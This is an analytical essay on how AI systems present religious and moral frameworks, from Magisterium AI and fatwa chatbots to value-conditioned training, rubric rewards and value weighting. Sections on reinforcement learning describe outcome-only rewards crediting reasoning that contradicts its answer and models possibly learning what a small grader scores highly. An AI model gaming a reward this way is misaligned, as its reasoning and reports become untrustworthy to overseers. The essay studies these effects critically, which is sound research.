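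The Muslim statements mainly restrict who may issue a ruling, and leave room for a model to report one. "Shafi'i jurists prescribe this prayer" is a detached statement, so a model can make it without claiming a mufti's authority. Najib's draft makes this distinction. It bars an AI from opening a religious answer with "The ruling is" and suggests "According to the scholars of" a named school instead. NU forbids believers from acting on an AI's answer, and this wording may not stop them from doing so.

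### How Magisterium AI chooses its sources

The best-known Catholic system is Magisterium AI, which the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders launched in 2023 through his company, Longbeard. (The magisterium is the church's authority to teach and the body of its teaching.) The system at first used only official church documents that Longbeard had selected, according to Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine*. By April 2024, USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* put the collection at more than 5,700 magisterial documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported a total of 27,000 documents and the company's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users.

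With only official documents, the system can report what the church teaches. The theological works also let it explain and defend that teaching, but the software then needs some way to keep a theologian's opinion from passing as doctrine. Kenny Ang, a priest who studied the system in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), raised this problem at a conference that China Christian Daily covered in *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025). He listed three open tasks: filtering the documents, adding more diverse sources from outside the official texts, and ranking sources by how recent and how authoritative they are. Recency and authority can conflict, since a recent papal interview has far less authority than an older council decree.

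"The AI is not the Magisterium," Sanders says in Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, and he compares using the system to searching a library. He also told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". A tool for spreading the faith can still report it accurately, but a student who wants the strongest objections to *Humanae Vitae* might find a better source elsewhere.

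Other systems leave the software less to decide. Elmahjub and colleagues describe a Saudi robot that answers only from fatwas scholars have already verified, and connects the user to a scholar when a question goes beyond them. This keeps the robot from inventing rulings, but it also means the robot won't answer new questions itself.

### Whom each procedure favours

Official approval is the obvious way to prevent misrepresentation, and Malaysia is trying it. The Star's *Jakim collaborating with Zetrix AI to create world's first Shariah-compliant AI framework* (2025) describes an agreement under which Jakim, the federal department for Islamic affairs, will provide verified fatwas and guidance on Islamic law through an official channel on a chatbot called NurAI. The National's opinion piece *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) proposes an "AI Fatwa Council" of scholars,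 technologists and ethicists for the wider Muslim world.

But sign-off favours whoever holds the office. A Shi'i user would have good reason to doubt that a Sunni state body would present Shi'i law as Shi'i jurists do. NurAI also works in Indonesian, Arabic and English, so its verified fatwas could reach people over whom Jakim has no authority, which is the importing that the Academy's secretary general warned about. Widening the membership helps a little. Singapore's Islamic council, MUIS, announced an expanded committee of seven full members and 22 associates, partly to improve representation (*Appointment of the new Fatwa Committee (2025-2028)*, 2025), but the council still decides whom to appoint. The objection is much weaker when the label is "Jakim's position", which is accurate even for a Muslim who rejects that position, rather than "the Islamic position", which would be false.

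Developers could instead offer several labelled sub-traditions and let the user choose. A Hanafi would then not receive a Shafi'i ruling, and small schools could have their own labels. But someone has to decide which sub-traditions to list. *Evaluating AI-Generated Fatwas* (Billah et al., 2023), an early test of ChatGPT and Google Bard, took the fatwas of two major organisations, NU and Muhammadiyah, as the authoritative standard for Indonesia, which leaves out Indonesian Muslims who follow neither. Labels can also hide disagreement within a school. NU relies primarily on Shafi'i law but gives weight to local custom and reaches its own decisions on new questions, so a thirteenth-century Shafi'i manual won't always match NU's view. Labels disadvantage reformers most, because a label usually refers to a school's established position, which reformers want to change.

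A community can also write the instructions itself. Najib's *SOUL.md*, dated February 2026, is an unusually complete attempt. It ranks six kinds of source, from the Qur'an down to general knowledge, and distinguishes definitive teachings from interpretive and disputed ones. It tells the AI to give all the major positions on disputed questions and never to declare one of the four Sunni schools superior. Scholars would revise the document through *Bahtsul Masail*, NU's forum for deliberating on legal questions.

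The draft also shows how a community's own document can disadvantage some of its members. The AI has to present NU's position as primary, acknowledge other "legitimate" scholarly views, and avoid promoting beliefs that contradict the fundamentals of NU's theology. The clause about disputes doesn't protect a dissenter whose view the leadership considers illegitimate. The draft is also so far one man's proposal for NU's leaders to review, so "community-written" overstates the community's role. To partly answer the objection, the writers could publish their names and how the community chose them, and attach dissenting opinions, as judges do, for the model to report as minority views.

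To use such a document for framework requests, a developer would also have to separate the account of what NU teaches from the rules about how its AI should behave. Najib wrote the document for an AI that serves believers from inside the tradition, so it includes duties to protect the faith and encourage religious learning. A non-Muslim student who asks what NU teaches needs the ranking of sources and the levels of certainty, but not those duties.

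An answer that cites its sources can still favour one side, because readers can check only what it includes. The Catholic scholar Zagano (2025), in *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, complains that Magisterium AI's programmers and bots seem to look for documents they like and ignore others. A reader could find every quotation in such an answer accurate and never learn what was missing. Citations can also be wrong, as the one to the Fiqh Academy was in a paper by specialists.

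Publishing the full list of documents, with the reasons for leaving others out, would let critics like Zagano test the charge. Asking people on the losing side of a dispute to review the answers would also help test it. A Catholic who rejects the ban on contraception can still judge whether an answer states the ban correctly, describes her own position in terms she would accept, and makes clear that the church's teaching office rejects that position.

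## Training a model on framework-specific answers

A prompt can draw only on what a model already associates with a framework. To make the model apply the framework more reliably, developers can train it on answers written from that framework's standpoint. In this method, called value-conditioned training, the input includes the requested value or framework, and the correct answer depends on it.

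Each training example is a triple of a situation, a perspective and the correct answer. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. If the perspective is "honesty", the correct answer is that the value opposes the lie. If it is "friend's well-being", the correct answer is that the value supports the lie. A model that ignored the perspective would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning would supply one approved reply about the lie, which the model could learn without taking the perspective into account.

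### Who wrote the correct answers

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, October 2025) is the fullest comparison of ways to do this. It uses two datasets, Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA, whose labels come from very different sources.

The situations in Value Kaleidoscope are ones people typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system for moral judgments. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, labelled each one as supporting the act, opposing it or possibly doing either, and wrote a short rationale. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan call the rationales human-written, but according to Sorensen and colleagues, people wrote only the situations.

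Three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the data, and all three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the labels. A separate study of 613 annotators from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between demographic groups in how much they agreed with GPT-4's lists, though all the annotators lived in the United States. These are good results, but approving a plausible label is easier than choosing one unprompted, and the reviewers weren't specialists in ethics. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups.

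A model trained on this data learns GPT-4's interpretation of "honesty" or "autonomy", and may also introduce its own oddities. The model Sorensen and colleagues trained on it classified "law-abiding behavior" as opposing "driving at the maximum speed of the road", although driving at the speed limit is legal.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys and the responses of thousands of Americans, broken down by 60 demographic groups. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan then kept only each group's most common answer to each question. An opinion held by 51% of liberals therefore gets the same label as one held by 95%, and the model learns to predict a group's most common opinion. For a religious group, that opinion may contradict the religion's teaching, as it does for American Catholics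 on contraception.

Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a way to examine models, not as a benchmark for developers to "indiscriminately" optimise. They pointed out that matching a group's opinions more closely doesn't always make a model better, since some of those opinions may be racist. Training a model to score well on OpinionQA comes close to the use they warned against.

### Training on answers alone

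In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the situation and the perspective and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so the penalty is 0.92 when the model gives the correct answer a 40% chance and 0.11 when it gives it a 90% chance. The model writes no reasoning, and the penalty depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

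Parappan and Henao built a small predictor on the same principle and trained it partly on Value Kaleidoscope's data. It represents the situation as a list of numbers, adds a second list learned for the relevant group of values, and turns the sum into a probability for each label. Training adds a penalty when the average prediction for a value group drifts from that group's actual labels. The penalty makes the probabilities more reliable for minority outlooks, but the predictor can't explain to a user why, for example, loyalty opposes an act.

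### Training on written reasoning

Developers can instead fine-tune the model to write out its reasoning (a "chain of thought") before it answers, which requires examples of reasoning to train on. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tried GPT-4's rationales from Value Kaleidoscope and, separately, new reasoning by GPT-4.1 Mini. They kept GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning when it reached the correct answer. Otherwise, they gave it the answer and asked for a justification that arrived there naturally at the end.

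Generating an argument for each label produces a complete set of examples, but some of them are rationalisations. If a label is wrong, the procedure generates a fluent argument for it, and the model learns from both.

Training on the new reasoning also produced slightly less accurate answers than training on answers alone. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan suspect this is because the new reasoning is longer, at 100–200 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 20–40 for GPT-4's rationales. The penalty is averaged over every token, so longer reasoning gives the answer much less weight in training. A three-token answer makes up about 9% of a 33-token example but only 2% of a 153-token one.

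### Rewarding the right answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, without needing examples of reasoning to copy. A simple program then checks the answer against the label. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan set the reward *r* to 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for the quality of the reasoning.

They used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in this study, and the algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. This is the attempt's advantage:

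*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts say correctly that honesty opposes the lie. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = 0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The algorithm makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If only 4 attempts had been correct, each would have had an advantage of 1.73, because success was rarer. If all 16 had been correct, their rewards would have been equal, and the model would have had nothing to learn from comparing them.

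The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning. Suppose one attempt argues that honesty opposes the lie and answers "opposes", while another argues that honesty supports the lie but answers "opposes" anyway. Both get a reward of 1, so training makes both more likely.

### What the training achieved

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 for comparison. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that matched the label. Consistency is the percentage of cases in which the reasoning supported the answer, as measured by the test described below.

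| Model and training | Value Kaleidoscope: accuracy | Value Kaleidoscope: consistency | OpinionQA: accuracy | OpinionQA: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 76.5 | 96.2 | 66.3 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 62.4 | 77.1 | 53.5 | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 77.1 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's rationales | 78.7 | 82.2 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning | 76.9 | 89.6 | 65.8 | 94.6 |
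| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 70.3 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate answers on both datasets, including with Qwen2.5 7B, a Chinese model of similar size. On Value Kaleidoscope it needed only 10–20% of the training examples to match the other methods, probably because the model learns from 16 attempts at each example. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models, scored 63.3% with the same Llama model, but it doesn't need labelled examples from the dataset.

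The labels came from GPT-4, so the trained Llama partly learned how GPT-4 labels things, including when to choose "either", which was the correct answer in 15.9% of cases. Its results therefore don't show that it understands values better than GPT-4.1. If each of the three labels counts equally, GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher, at 72.3% against 71.6%. Without the "either" cases, Llama's accuracy rises to 89.5%, so it had much less trouble telling support from opposition than recognising when the answer depends on the circumstances.

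Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also ran the reasoning through an automatic filter for offensive language. On Value Kaleidoscope, the filter flagged 10.05% of the reasoning after reinforcement learning, up from 7.75% before. Nearly all of the flags were for violence, which is hard to avoid because the dataset includes trolley problems.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

A user who asks for a framework's reasoning needs the reasoning to lead to the answer. To test whether Llama's did, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan took 1,000 examples from each dataset. For each example, they showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the situation and Llama's reasoning, but not the perspective or Llama's answer, and asked it to choose the answer that the reasoning best supported. The reasoning passed if Claude chose the same answer as Llama.

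This test measures whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer, though they call it a test of faithfulness. Llama can misread the value and still pass, as long as the misreading leads to the answer it gives. The test also can't show whether Llama used the reasoning to reach its answer.

After reinforcement learning, 77.3% of answers on Value Kaleidoscope passed, compared with 89.6% after fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan think reinforcement learning encouraged Llama to consider several points of view, which made its main position harder to identify. In the failed cases, 58.6% of answers were "neither", their label for "either", compared with 15.9% of correct answers. They also read 20 failed cases and found phrases such as "on the other hand" or "with reservations" in all of them.

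This may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. Llama's consistency on Value Kaleidoscope was already 77.1% before any training, so reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Consistency did fall by almost nine points on OpinionQA, but the paper doesn't examine those cases. It also doesn't count how often the hedging phrases appear in reasoning that passed or in the untrained model's reasoning.

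One of the paper's examples also looks more like a contradiction than a balanced discussion. The situation is diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and the perspective is autonomy. Llama writes that this breaches the autonomy of the person who would die, because that person never consented. It then concludes that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", yet its final answer is that autonomy opposes it. Because that answer matches the label, this attempt would have earned the full reward in training.

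That suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the reward depends only on the final answer. The training doesn't penalise reasoning that supports a different answer, so there is no reason to expect consistency to improve with accuracy. The gap between 77.3% and 89.6% would then come mostly from the fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 Mini was told to end each justification with its conclusion, and a model that copies this habit will pass the test more often even if its reasoning is no better.

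Experiments on other tasks support this explanation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 tasks such as geometry problems, rewarding only correct answers. They measured two properties of the reasoning:

- Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the model already favoured its final answer.
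- Sufficiency is whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

In the main experiment, on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, improved its performance about as much.

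Llama's accuracy rose by about 19 points on each of the two moral datasets, a gain well within the range where Yu and colleagues found that reasoning often deteriorates. On Value Kaleidoscope, fine-tuning on answers alone had already raised accuracy by 14.7 points, so most of the gain there was possible without reasoning. The task may not require much reasoning, since it involves questions such as whether honesty opposes a lie.

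Model size also matters. GPT-4.1 passed the consistency test about 96% of the time with no special training, so the problem may be much smaller in today's leading models. But a model can write reasoning that supports its answer without having used that reasoning to find it, so a high score wouldn't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Developers can change a reward that ignores the reasoning. Yu and colleagues added reward terms for causal importance and sufficiency, which improved both without making the answers less accurate. Fine-tuning on a small number of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning also helped. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tried reasoning examples and reinforcement learning only separately, so combining them is an obvious next experiment for value-conditioned training.

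Studies of models that answer questions about images had similar results. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 51% to 54% but made the reasoning less reliable. A reward based on ranking the attempts in each group improved both accuracy and reasoning. *CORA* (2026) adds a reward for consistency between reasoning and answer, which generally improved the answers too, particularly on multi-step puzzles.

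None of these rewards would check that the reasoning belongs to the requested framework. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to reward that directly. The model got 3 points for choosing the action that fits the framework, −1 for choosing one that doesn't, and −3 for an unclear choice. It also got 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning from a list associated with the framework, up to a maximum of 2. This maximum keeps the vocabulary from outweighing the choice, since a wrong action with the full bonus scores 1 and a right action with no bonus scores 3. But if two answers both choose the right action, the one with more listed words can score higher even if its argument is worse.

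An and Du trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each of three frameworks, using 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree, and tested it on 50 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, alignment with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and alignment with deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. The formula for alignment converts the three frameworks' raw scores into shares that add up to 1, so 0.964 doesn't mean that 96% of the choices were utilitarian. A setting called the temperature controls how large the differences between the shares are. At a temperature of 1 no framework could score above 0.58, so An and Du must have used a lower temperature, which made the differences larger than in the raw scores. They also reported the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which inflates the results.

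Claude Sonnet 4 determined which actions counted as correct by reasoning from a short description of each framework. In one case, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and Claude concluded that a utilitarian would kill him. An act utilitarian could well disagree, because killing the wounded gives the enemy a reason to do the same. The prompts used to test the three models also didn't mention a framework, so An and Du had changed each model's default values rather than taught one model to switch frameworks on request.

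### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can reward the substance of an argument. It is a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks an answer against one by one. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned the rubrics of MoReBench into a reward for reinforcement learning. Part of that benchmark asks for reasoning under a named ethical theory. Criteria have positive weights if they describe something a good answer does and negative weights if they describe a fault. The reward is the share of the positive weight that the answer earns minus the share of the negative weight that it incurs, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

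Take the doctor whose patient's family wants to hide a terminal diagnosis, and suppose an invented rubric for an act-utilitarian answer has these criteria:

- estimates the effects on the patient (+3)
- counts the family's burden (+2)
- considers the chance that she finds out (+1)
- rests the conclusion on the patient's rights (−2)
- reaches no conclusion (−1)

If an answer estimates the effects on the patient and considers the chance of discovery, but recommends telling her because she has a right to know, it scores 4/6 − 2/3 = 0. A reward based only on the recommendation could have given it the full score.

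Using GPT-5 to grade every attempt would have cost too much, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its grading and supply the rewards. The small grader agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on ordinary dilemmas but only 69% of the time on questions about a named theory. With the best of five algorithms, scores on the theory questions rose from 0.45 to 0.76 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.49 to 0.74 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The small grader seems to have produced these scores too, so some of the gain may come from learning what it scores highly rather than from reasoning better.

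*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related weakness, "vacuous credit", in which a grader marks a criterion as met even though the answer lacks the required content. The paper's examples are medical, but a grader in ethics might similarly credit "counts the family's burden" to an answer that mentions the family and never weighs the burden against anything. Explicit checks for the required content improved results in *MetaRubric*.

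Training on rubrics can also make answers more alike. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared six answers, from models trained with three algorithms, to a dilemma about a fashion blogger under pressure to praise a bad dress. All six described the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended an honest but constructive review plus a private word with the brand. The dilemma didn't name a framework, so some similarity is harmless. But if a model used the same template for a utilitarian and a Kantian, it would be hard to believe that either theory had shaped the argument. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

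### Examples without human labels

All these methods need someone to supply correct answers or criteria. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) instead describes a method that uses a language model to infer a group's answers by searching for a coherent set. The search starts with random answers to a list of questions and repeatedly changes them, mostly keeping changes that make each answer easier for the model to predict from the others. If someone supports higher taxes on the rich, for example, the model may predict that they also support a higher minimum wage. The final answers are used as examples in a prompt, so the method doesn't change the model's weights. Developers could in principle also use the answers for training.

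With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the inferred examples worked about as well as examples based on people's real answers. They gave an accuracy of 71.7%, against 71.2% with real answers, for the opinions of different countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for American political affiliations. The second test uses a selection of OpinionQA questions, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Mahbub and colleagues then altered the inferred answers to make them less coherent but equally accurate. Performance on both tests fell by about eight points, so the examples' consistency mattered as well as their accuracy.

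The method depends on what the model's training data contains about a group. It worked poorly for Nigeria until Mahbub and colleagues added four real answers to questions on which the model was least certain. This raised accuracy by 33 points to 70%, while adding four answers to randomly chosen questions resulted in only 42% accuracy. On three of the four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with the inferred examples than without them.

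Mahbub and colleagues tested this approach on countries, political affiliations and styles of conversation, but not on ethical theories. It might suit theories well, since their conclusions are supposed to follow from a few principles. But a model that confuses act with rule utilitarianism could give answers that are consistent with each other and wrong for a user who wanted act utilitarianism. Someone who knows the theory would still have to check a few cases on which the two theories disagree.

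### From a value to a theory

Most of the evidence on value-conditioned training concerns short labels such as "honesty" or "the right to life". Like a prompt that names a single value, such a label includes no rule for resolving conflicts between values. A model could correctly label honesty as opposing the doctor's concealment and the patient's peace of mind as supporting it, and still be unable to predict what an act utilitarian would do.

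The tests also measure a narrow kind of generalisation. The situations in the Value Kaleidoscope test set are new to the model, but many of the values aren't. The dataset contains 97,700 situation-value pairs but only 4,200 different values, so each value appears about 23 times on average. A high score shows that a model can apply a familiar value to a new situation, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar framework. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan acknowledge that their approach depends on labelled examples from the domain in question.

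Sorensen and colleagues tested whether learning about values carries over to moral theories. They took a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Value Kaleidoscope and tested it, without further training, on ETHICS, a benchmark of crowdsourced judgments grouped by moral theory. It scored 76.5% on utilitarianism (guessing would score 50%), 33.1% on virtue ethics (8.2%) and 19.8% on deontology (6.3%). ChatGPT, then a much stronger model overall, scored 59.4%, 24.9% and 20.6%. So the training did carry over to some extent, but this was a small model in 2023, and the benchmark tests brief judgments, not arguments. A stronger test would train a model on value labels, ask it to argue a hard case from a theory absent from the training data, and then change one fact to see whether the argument changes as the theory requires.

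## Weighting several values at once

A label such as "honesty" has no rule for resolving conflicts between values. A developer can supply one by attaching a number to each value. A standpoint then becomes a list, such as care 1 and liberty 0.5, and a program can compare any answer with it. The result depends heavily on what the numbers measure, which differs between two recent methods.

### Choosing the closest response

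*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes few-shot comparative regression, a method in which a language model scores candidate responses and a formula chooses between them. The user's target is a set of attributes with a desired level, from 0 to 1, for each. For each attribute, the prompt gives a definition and five scored examples that resemble the question. The model then assesses all the candidates together, writing one sentence of reasoning and a score from 0 to 100 for each.

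The program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and calculates how far each response is from the target. If *s* stands for a response's scores and *t* for the target levels, the distance is

*d* = √[(*s*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *t*₂)² + … + (*s*ₙ − *t*ₙ)²]

and the response with the smallest distance wins. Take the doctor whose patient's family wants to hide a terminal diagnosis. Suppose the model scores hiding it 0.7 for care and 0.3 for liberty, and scores asking the patient how much she wants to know 0.8 and 0.9. If the user's target is 1 for both, hiding is at a distance of 0.76 and asking at 0.22, so the program picks asking.

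To test the method, Adams and colleagues adapted two existing datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) contains questions from Reddit with chatbot replies. Three crowdworkers annotated each reply with a moral rule of thumb, noting whether the reply agrees with the rule and which of six moral foundations it involves (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity). Adams and colleagues scored agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0, then added the three workers' scores to get the reply's label. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, contains replies rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so it tests the method but not its use in ethics.

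A choice was correct if the human labels put that reply closest to the target. The table shows the percentage of correct choices over a sample of targets, alongside the percentage when the target was only described in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Llama model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 3 billion parameters | 55.1 | 58.1 |
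| MIC | 70 billion parameters | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion parameters | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion parameters | 57.2 | 68.4 |

The method beat prompting every time, but 58.9% on moral questions is weak, and using a far larger model barely improved it. The labels may be part of the problem, because a reply gets a neutral 0.5 for sanctity whenever the three workers happened to write rules about something else.

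The method seems to reduce leakage. When free to choose, the models tended to pick replies that score high on every attribute, and prompting had trouble overcoming this when the target was low. Comparative regression was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones, probably because the model only scores the replies. It is slower, taking the smaller Llama 131 seconds per MIC question compared with 8 for prompting, but a developer can store the scores and reuse them for other targets.

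A more basic limitation is that a target specifies how much of an attribute the user wants, but not how important that attribute is. Suppose the user above wants as much care as possible and is neutral about liberty, so the target is 1 for care and 0.5 for liberty. Hiding the diagnosis is now 0.36 from the target, and asking is 0.45 from it. The program therefore picks hiding, even though asking scores higher on both attributes, because it counts the extra respect for the patient's liberty as an error. The user could drop liberty from the target, but then it would not count at all. Adams and colleagues leave weights for importance to future work.

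### Setting and measuring the strength of a value

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) studies text that the model writes itself. It extends the definition of steerable pluralism so that a request pairs each value *a*ᵢ with an intensity λᵢ, the strength at which the response should express that value. A model is steerable with intensity if, for a question *x* and response *y*, the measured intensity *I*(*y* | *x*, *a*ᵢ) is approximately λᵢ for every value requested.

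This definition needs a reliable way to measure intensity. When Kim and colleagues asked several LLM judges to rate texts from −10 to 10, the judges' scores flipped between support and opposition in 48% of cases. The rate was only 29% for rankings, so *VALUEFLOW* has a judge rank each response among five texts with known scores, and repeats this three times with different texts. For benevolence, these might include "Rescuing people from concentration camps" (8.5) and a confession of not helping an old lady up (−7.5). A statistical model finds the score that best explains the rankings. It assumes that a text with score θ₁ ranks above one with score θ₂ with probability e^θ₁/(e^θ₁ + e^θ₂), so texts with similar scores often swap places.

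The known scores come from a very large number of comparisons by language models, whose choices matched human choices about 85% of the time. But Kim and colleagues calculated the scores separately for each value, so a 5 for benevolence and a 5 for tradition are not on a common scale. A model therefore can't use them to work out how much tradition to give up for a given gain in benevolence.

Kim and colleagues set the strength of each value by telling the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects it. They coded these levels as +2, +1, −1 and −2. They tested ten models on 32 values, including the seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross and several kinds of human rights. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted far in both directions, while Claude Sonnet 4 shifted little, especially when told to reject benevolence. Newer models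 have since replaced all three.

The wording of a value also mattered. Models told to reject conformity still scored 4.7 for it, but the score fell to −1.7 when they were instead told to reject its two components, conformity to rules and conformity to other people. In 100-turn conversations, an instruction about benevolence given at the start gradually lost its effect.

### What happens when values are combined

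The effects of two similar values roughly added up. Asking for one at +2 and the other at +1 moved the response further toward the first than the second, and swapping the numbers reversed this. Opposed values traded off against each other. When the model was told to reject both conformity and hedonism at −2, one usually fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly.

A theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz offers an explanation. It arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives 12 conflicting pairs from this circle, such as power and universalism. Rejecting conformity tends to favour hedonism, so a model told to reject both receives conflicting instructions. A person who rejected both would have to compromise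 too, so the trade-off isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

The results for five values are more worrying. Kim and colleagues assigned the strengths 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2 in different orders, and the value at +2 largely determined the responses. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, the responses were close to neutral on benevolence instead of opposed to it. Conformity could fall even when they prompted for more of it. A user who specifies five strengths may therefore get an answer that mainly reflects the strongest.

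Another way to combine values is to change the model's internal states. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a separate adjustment for each value, although three of their six dimensions, including verbosity, concern style.

### Why finite weights can't express an absolute prohibition

Even if better methods gave developers true weights, which fix how much of one value makes up for a loss of another, some moral frameworks would still not fit, such as one that forbids lying whatever the benefit. (Weights for how probable someone thinks each moral theory is are a separate matter.) Suppose lying subtracts 0.9 from an action's score and each unit of benefit adds 0.1. A lie that brings 8 units of benefit scores −0.1, so the rule against lying holds. A lie that brings 10 units scores +0.1, so the rule gives way. Raising the penalty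 for lying to 900 only moves the limit from 9 units to 9,000. In general, if the penalty is *c* and each unit of benefit adds *b*, the rule gives way once the benefit exceeds *c*/*b* units, which is finite for any finite *c*.

An absolutist holds that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. As examples of absolutists, Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent and, more tentatively, Robert Nozick on violating rights against coercion. A model that represented their views with weights would give the right verdict in everyday cases but would approve a forbidden act when the stakes were high enough.

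The argument assumes that benefits can grow without limit. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) describes how to avoid that assumption. If the first person's headache counts as 1, the second's as ½, the third's as ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a death that counts as 2 is worse than any number of headaches. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) likewise defends absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability.

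Scores between 0 and 1 have the same effect. In a weighted version of the distance formula, each attribute could add at most its own weight to the squared distance. A yes-or-no rule weighted above 5 would therefore always outweigh five other attributes weighted 1 each. But the scale no longer captures large differences. A response that saves one life and a response that saves a thousand might both score 1 for care. Smith objects that diminishing values treat one person's wellbeing as less important than another's, which most moral theories would reject.

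An infinite weight doesn't work either, because infinity multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinity. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one-in-100-million chance. With an infinite penalty for death, all three come out equally bad.

### Lexical ordering and the problem of risk

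A lexical ordering avoids weights by ranking options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing them on the most important consideration first and on the next only if they tie. In the diagnosis case, suppose the first number counts lies and the second measures welfare, using the invented values from earlier and a 10% chance of discovery. Telling the patient scores (0, −4) and concealment scores (−1, −3.5). Telling her wins on the first number, and would still win if it lowered welfare by 4,000 units. The method also ranks the three medicines correctly, since −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 all differ.

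Doctors, however, are rarely certain what their words will do. Suppose a comforting remark has a 1% chance of deceiving the patient. Its first number is −0.01, so saying nothing always beats it, however much comfort it would bring. Huemer argues that absolutists have three possible responses to risk, all of them bad:

- If any risk of breaking the rule is forbidden, almost everything is forbidden.
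- If only certain violations are forbidden, the rule almost never applies.
- If risks are forbidden above some threshold, two acts can each be permissible when doing both is not. With a threshold of 5%, the doctor may make either of two remarks that each have an independent 4% chance of deceiving, but making both carries a risk of nearly 8%.

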